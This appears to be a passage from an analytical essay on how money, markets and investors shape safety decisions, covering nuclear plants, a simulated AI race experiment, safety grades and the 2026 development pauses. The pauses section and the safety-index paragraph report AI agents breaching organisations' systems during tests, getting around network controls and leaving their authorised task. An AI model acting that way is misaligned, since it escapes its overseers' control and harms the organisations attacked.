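American nuclear plants offer a test of the opposite worry, that owners sheltered from the market grow careless. Until the late 1990s, most belonged to utilities whose regulated prices covered their costs. After electricity markets opened, about half of the reactors went to independent companies that depended on market prices for their income. Many feared that the new owners would cut corners.

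*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared nuclear plants that were sold with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales. Safety seemed to improve at the sold plants, which had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and whose workers received less radiation. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare. The sold plants also produced more electricity, which one might have expected to cause more accidents.

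Hausman attributes this to the cost of an outage. A running reactor makes electricity very cheaply, so an independent owner lost a lot of profit each day a safety problem kept it shut. A utility that could recover its costs through regulated prices had less to lose. This supports the view that a soft budget constraint makes firms less careful.

However, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) disputes the size of the improvement. After corrections to the data and methods, the effect on unplanned power changes was much smaller, and it became insignificant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. It seems fairly safe to conclude that exposing the plants to the market did no visible harm, but not that it made them much safer.

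The result also depended on a regulator that could close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner might have kept a faulty reactor running and collected the profit. Hausman also warns that owners of plants near permanent closure might skip repairs, because they have no future profits to protect. An AI developer with three months of cash left and a powerful untested model likewise has little to lose by releasing it. This is the best argument for rescuing a failing developer, or at least paying for an orderly closure.

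None of these studies measured catastrophes, and fewer small accidents don't guarantee fewer large ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Investigators cited by Cohn and Wardlaw partly blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve, made under pressure to cut costs. BP made a profit of around $20 billion that year, so the pressure didn't come from a lack of money. A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had taken its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it counted harmful chatbot answers but neglected the risk of a model escaping its control.

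### Falling behind in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when safety slows them down. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Each participant played a company racing against one rival. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize.

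Unsafe choices increased a player's risk of a setback, which would make a winner lose everything earned in the game. Only players who chose the unsafe option in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 90% group, a winner who chose the unsafe option in half of the rounds had a 45% chance of losing everything.

Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to behaviour, and neither did participants' general willingness to take risks, which Fernández Domingos and Han had measured beforehand. They had registered both tests before the experiment, and neither supported their predictions. They then looked for other explanations in the data.

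The opponent's last move was the clearest predictor of a participant's choice. The odds that a participant would choose the unsafe option roughly doubled after the opponent had done so. Position in the race also seemed to matter. If both players had just chosen safely, each extra step a participant was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter.

The title overstates the effect of falling behind. That effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out each participant's first choice. In a simpler version, players who were ahead chose the unsafe option slightly more often, though that result was not significant at the usual level either. The evidence that people copy a reckless rival is much stronger, but it is still correlational, because earlier rounds influenced both players.

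With strategic capital, the greater worry may be that developers copy each other. The race models suggest that a developer a year behind hardly changes how fast the leaders go. But if it releases a dangerous product that attracts attention, a leader may feel it has to respond, whether or not its odds justify doing so. The experiment can't show how likely this is among several companies, because every race had two players.

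Money could also reduce the temptation to catch up unsafely. Participants could go faster only by being less safe, whereas a developer with a rich owner can buy more chips or hire more researchers. Falling behind might therefore be most dangerous for a developer with enough money to stay in the race but too little to catch up safely. The participants also risked only their own winnings, so a developer whose mistakes mostly hurt other people has less reason to hold back than they did.

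### Safety grades and sources of money

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks independent experts to grade developers for its AI Safety Index. The grades cover areas such as testing, published plans for controlling dangerous models, and information sharing. The table groups the December 2025 grades by each developer's main source of money at the time.

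| Developer | Main source of money in late 2025 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside investors, customers | C+ |
| OpenAI | Outside investors, customers | C+ |
| xAI | Outside investors | D |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Outside investors, some of them state-owned | D |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company | C |
| Meta | Parent company | D |
| DeepSeek | Parent hedge fund | D |
| Alibaba | Parent company | D− |

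On the usual American scale, where a C is worth two points and a D one, the developers with outside investors average about 1.7 and those with a parent company about 1.2. If we move xAI to the second group because SpaceX bought it two months later, the averages become 1.9 and 1.1. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, developers with outside investors would have the lower average.

Eight companies are too few to separate the effect of money from their other differences. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and DeepMind's founders worried about the dangers of AI long before they sold the company to Google. All three Chinese developers have low grades, perhaps partly because they publish less in English or answer to different rules. The three best grades also went to companies with some of the most capable models, and a company that is ahead risks less by taking time for tests.

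The index mostly measures what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. In the summer of 2026, models from the two top-graded companies broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Those companies may have had more such incidents than their rivals, or they may have looked harder for them and admitted more.

### The pauses of 2026

Several leading developers held back work in 2026, and these cases offer more direct evidence of what makes a company stop. OpenAI described its August measures in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Mark Zuckerberg disclosed Meta's delay in September.

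| Developer | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training for two weeks; its largest planned run until 28 August | Its AI agents attacked the software company Hugging Face during a test |
| OpenAI, September | Other training and most use of its strongest models with outside tools; the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | An agent got around network controls; Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised task |
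| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests; some higher-risk training for several weeks | Its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests |
| Meta, by September | Release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could all afford to wait. Even if every chip OpenAI used had stood idle for two weeks, the cost would have been about $1.9 billion at its planned compute spending for the year, a small fraction of what it had raised in March. Anthropic had large cash reserves, and Meta had its advertising income.

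Plentiful money may have made these decisions easier, but it doesn't explain their timing. OpenAI had as much money in June as in August, but paused only after the attack. A developer short of cash might have carried on after the same incident, or it might have stopped for fear of lawsuits and lost customers. No such developer is known to have faced the choice in 2026, so there is no case to compare with OpenAI's.

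Money wasn't enough to make Anthropic keep its earlier promise to pause. Semafor reported that in February 2026 the company dropped a commitment to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic raised $30 billion that month, so it could have paid for a long pause. It worried that rivals would use the time to get ahead, and more money for every developer would not solve that problem.

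There is no public sign that any investor asked for these pauses or objected to them. Investors didn't obviously punish OpenAI either. Its valuation still rose in the autumn funding round, and press accounts linked the shortfall in that round to wider market worries. Meta's shareholders couldn't have overruled Zuckerberg, who suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

### Investors who own several rivals

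In theory, an investor with shares in competing developers, which economists call *common ownership*, should want a slower and safer race. When one of its companies takes business from another, the investor gains on one holding and loses on the other, while a catastrophe would hurt both.

In a hypothetical race, three equally strong developers compete for a prize worth $900 billion. One could skip some tests to raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, taking 5 points from each of the other two, but this would add a 1% risk of a catastrophe that left all three with nothing. An investor with 2% of that developer and no other shares would gain about $1.7 billion on average. An investor with 2% of all three would lose $180 million on average, because the developer's gain would be offset by the other two's losses, leaving only the added risk of catastrophe.

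The result changes quickly if the stakes are unequal. An investor with 2% of the reckless developer and 0.5% of each rival would still gain about $1.2 billion. The sizes of most of MGX's stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are undisclosed, so we can't tell whether it would gain or lose. MGX also has no known stake in DeepSeek or Moonshot, which might win the prize if the American developers slowed down.

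The best-known evidence that common ownership reduces competition comes from airlines. In 2018 José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that overlapping shareholders had raised American air fares by 3–7%. They compared changes in fares and ownership on individual routes, and studied a merger of two large fund managers that increased the overlap for reasons unrelated to ticket prices.

Other economists have challenged this result. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone found that the link came from airlines' market shares, which form part of the ownership measure, rather than from who owned the airlines. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson studied breakfast cereals and found that prices were more consistent with companies pursuing their own profits than with companies serving common owners. Even if the airline estimate is right, it may not apply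 to decisions about delaying an AI model. Higher fares are an easy way to please shareholders, whereas a delay costs money now to prevent a loss that may never come.

Investors would also need a way to influence developers, and many investors have few or no votes. They could still persuade managers in private or refuse to join the next funding round. But if an investor arranged for several rival developers to slow down together, competition authorities might treat that as an illegal agreement.

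MGX has given no public sign that it wants AI developers to slow down. Varghese reports that at the October review, MGX's directors noted strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI, and faster growth in SpaceX's income from renting out computers. Such an account wouldn't include a private request for caution, but none of the three companies has mentioned one either.

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Their strategic interest in selling chips and computing power makes them reliable funders, but it also makes them unlikely to advocate restraint. A slower race would protect the value of their shares but probably reduce those sales. If Nvidia owned 1% of a developer, a pause that added $10 billion to the developer's value would add $100 million to the value of Nvidia's stake. A postponed order for $1 billion of chips could easily cost Nvidia more than that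 in profit, unless another customer bought them.

The most prominent call for a slower pace in 2026 came from an executive, Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In September he proposed that developers coordinate their progress and let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. The two companies share several large investors, but there is no evidence that those investors suggested it.

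### Safety conditions

Some funders have backed AI developers out of concern for safety. In 2017 the American philanthropic organisation Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned about the dangers of AI, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. This funding was strategic in that the funders wanted more than a financial return, but the sums were tiny by 2026 standards.

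The large strategic investors haven't published any comparable demands. MGX said that Anthropic's $65 billion round would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research", which includes work on how models arrive at their answers, but that statement doesn't give MGX a right to withhold funds if Anthropic spends less on such research. South Korea did enforce a condition when it dropped Naver from its contest, but that condition required the model to be Korean and didn't concern safety.

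Amazon and Google attached conditions to the further money they promised Anthropic, although none of those conditions is publicly known to concern safety. A fund could likewise withhold half of its money until an outside evaluator had tested the developer's next model. The fund would have to specify the tests beforehand and accept a delay if the model failed, or the developer could treat the condition as a formality.

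A developer with many willing investors can refuse such terms. Investors wanted far more shares than Anthropic sold in its public offering, so a fund that insisted on an audit would have lost its place to another buyer. A developer that depends on one owner has much less choice. If SpaceX alone keeps Grok at the frontier, it could require almost any precaution before paying for the next version. A government rescuing its national champion could do the same, provided it set the conditions before handing over the money.
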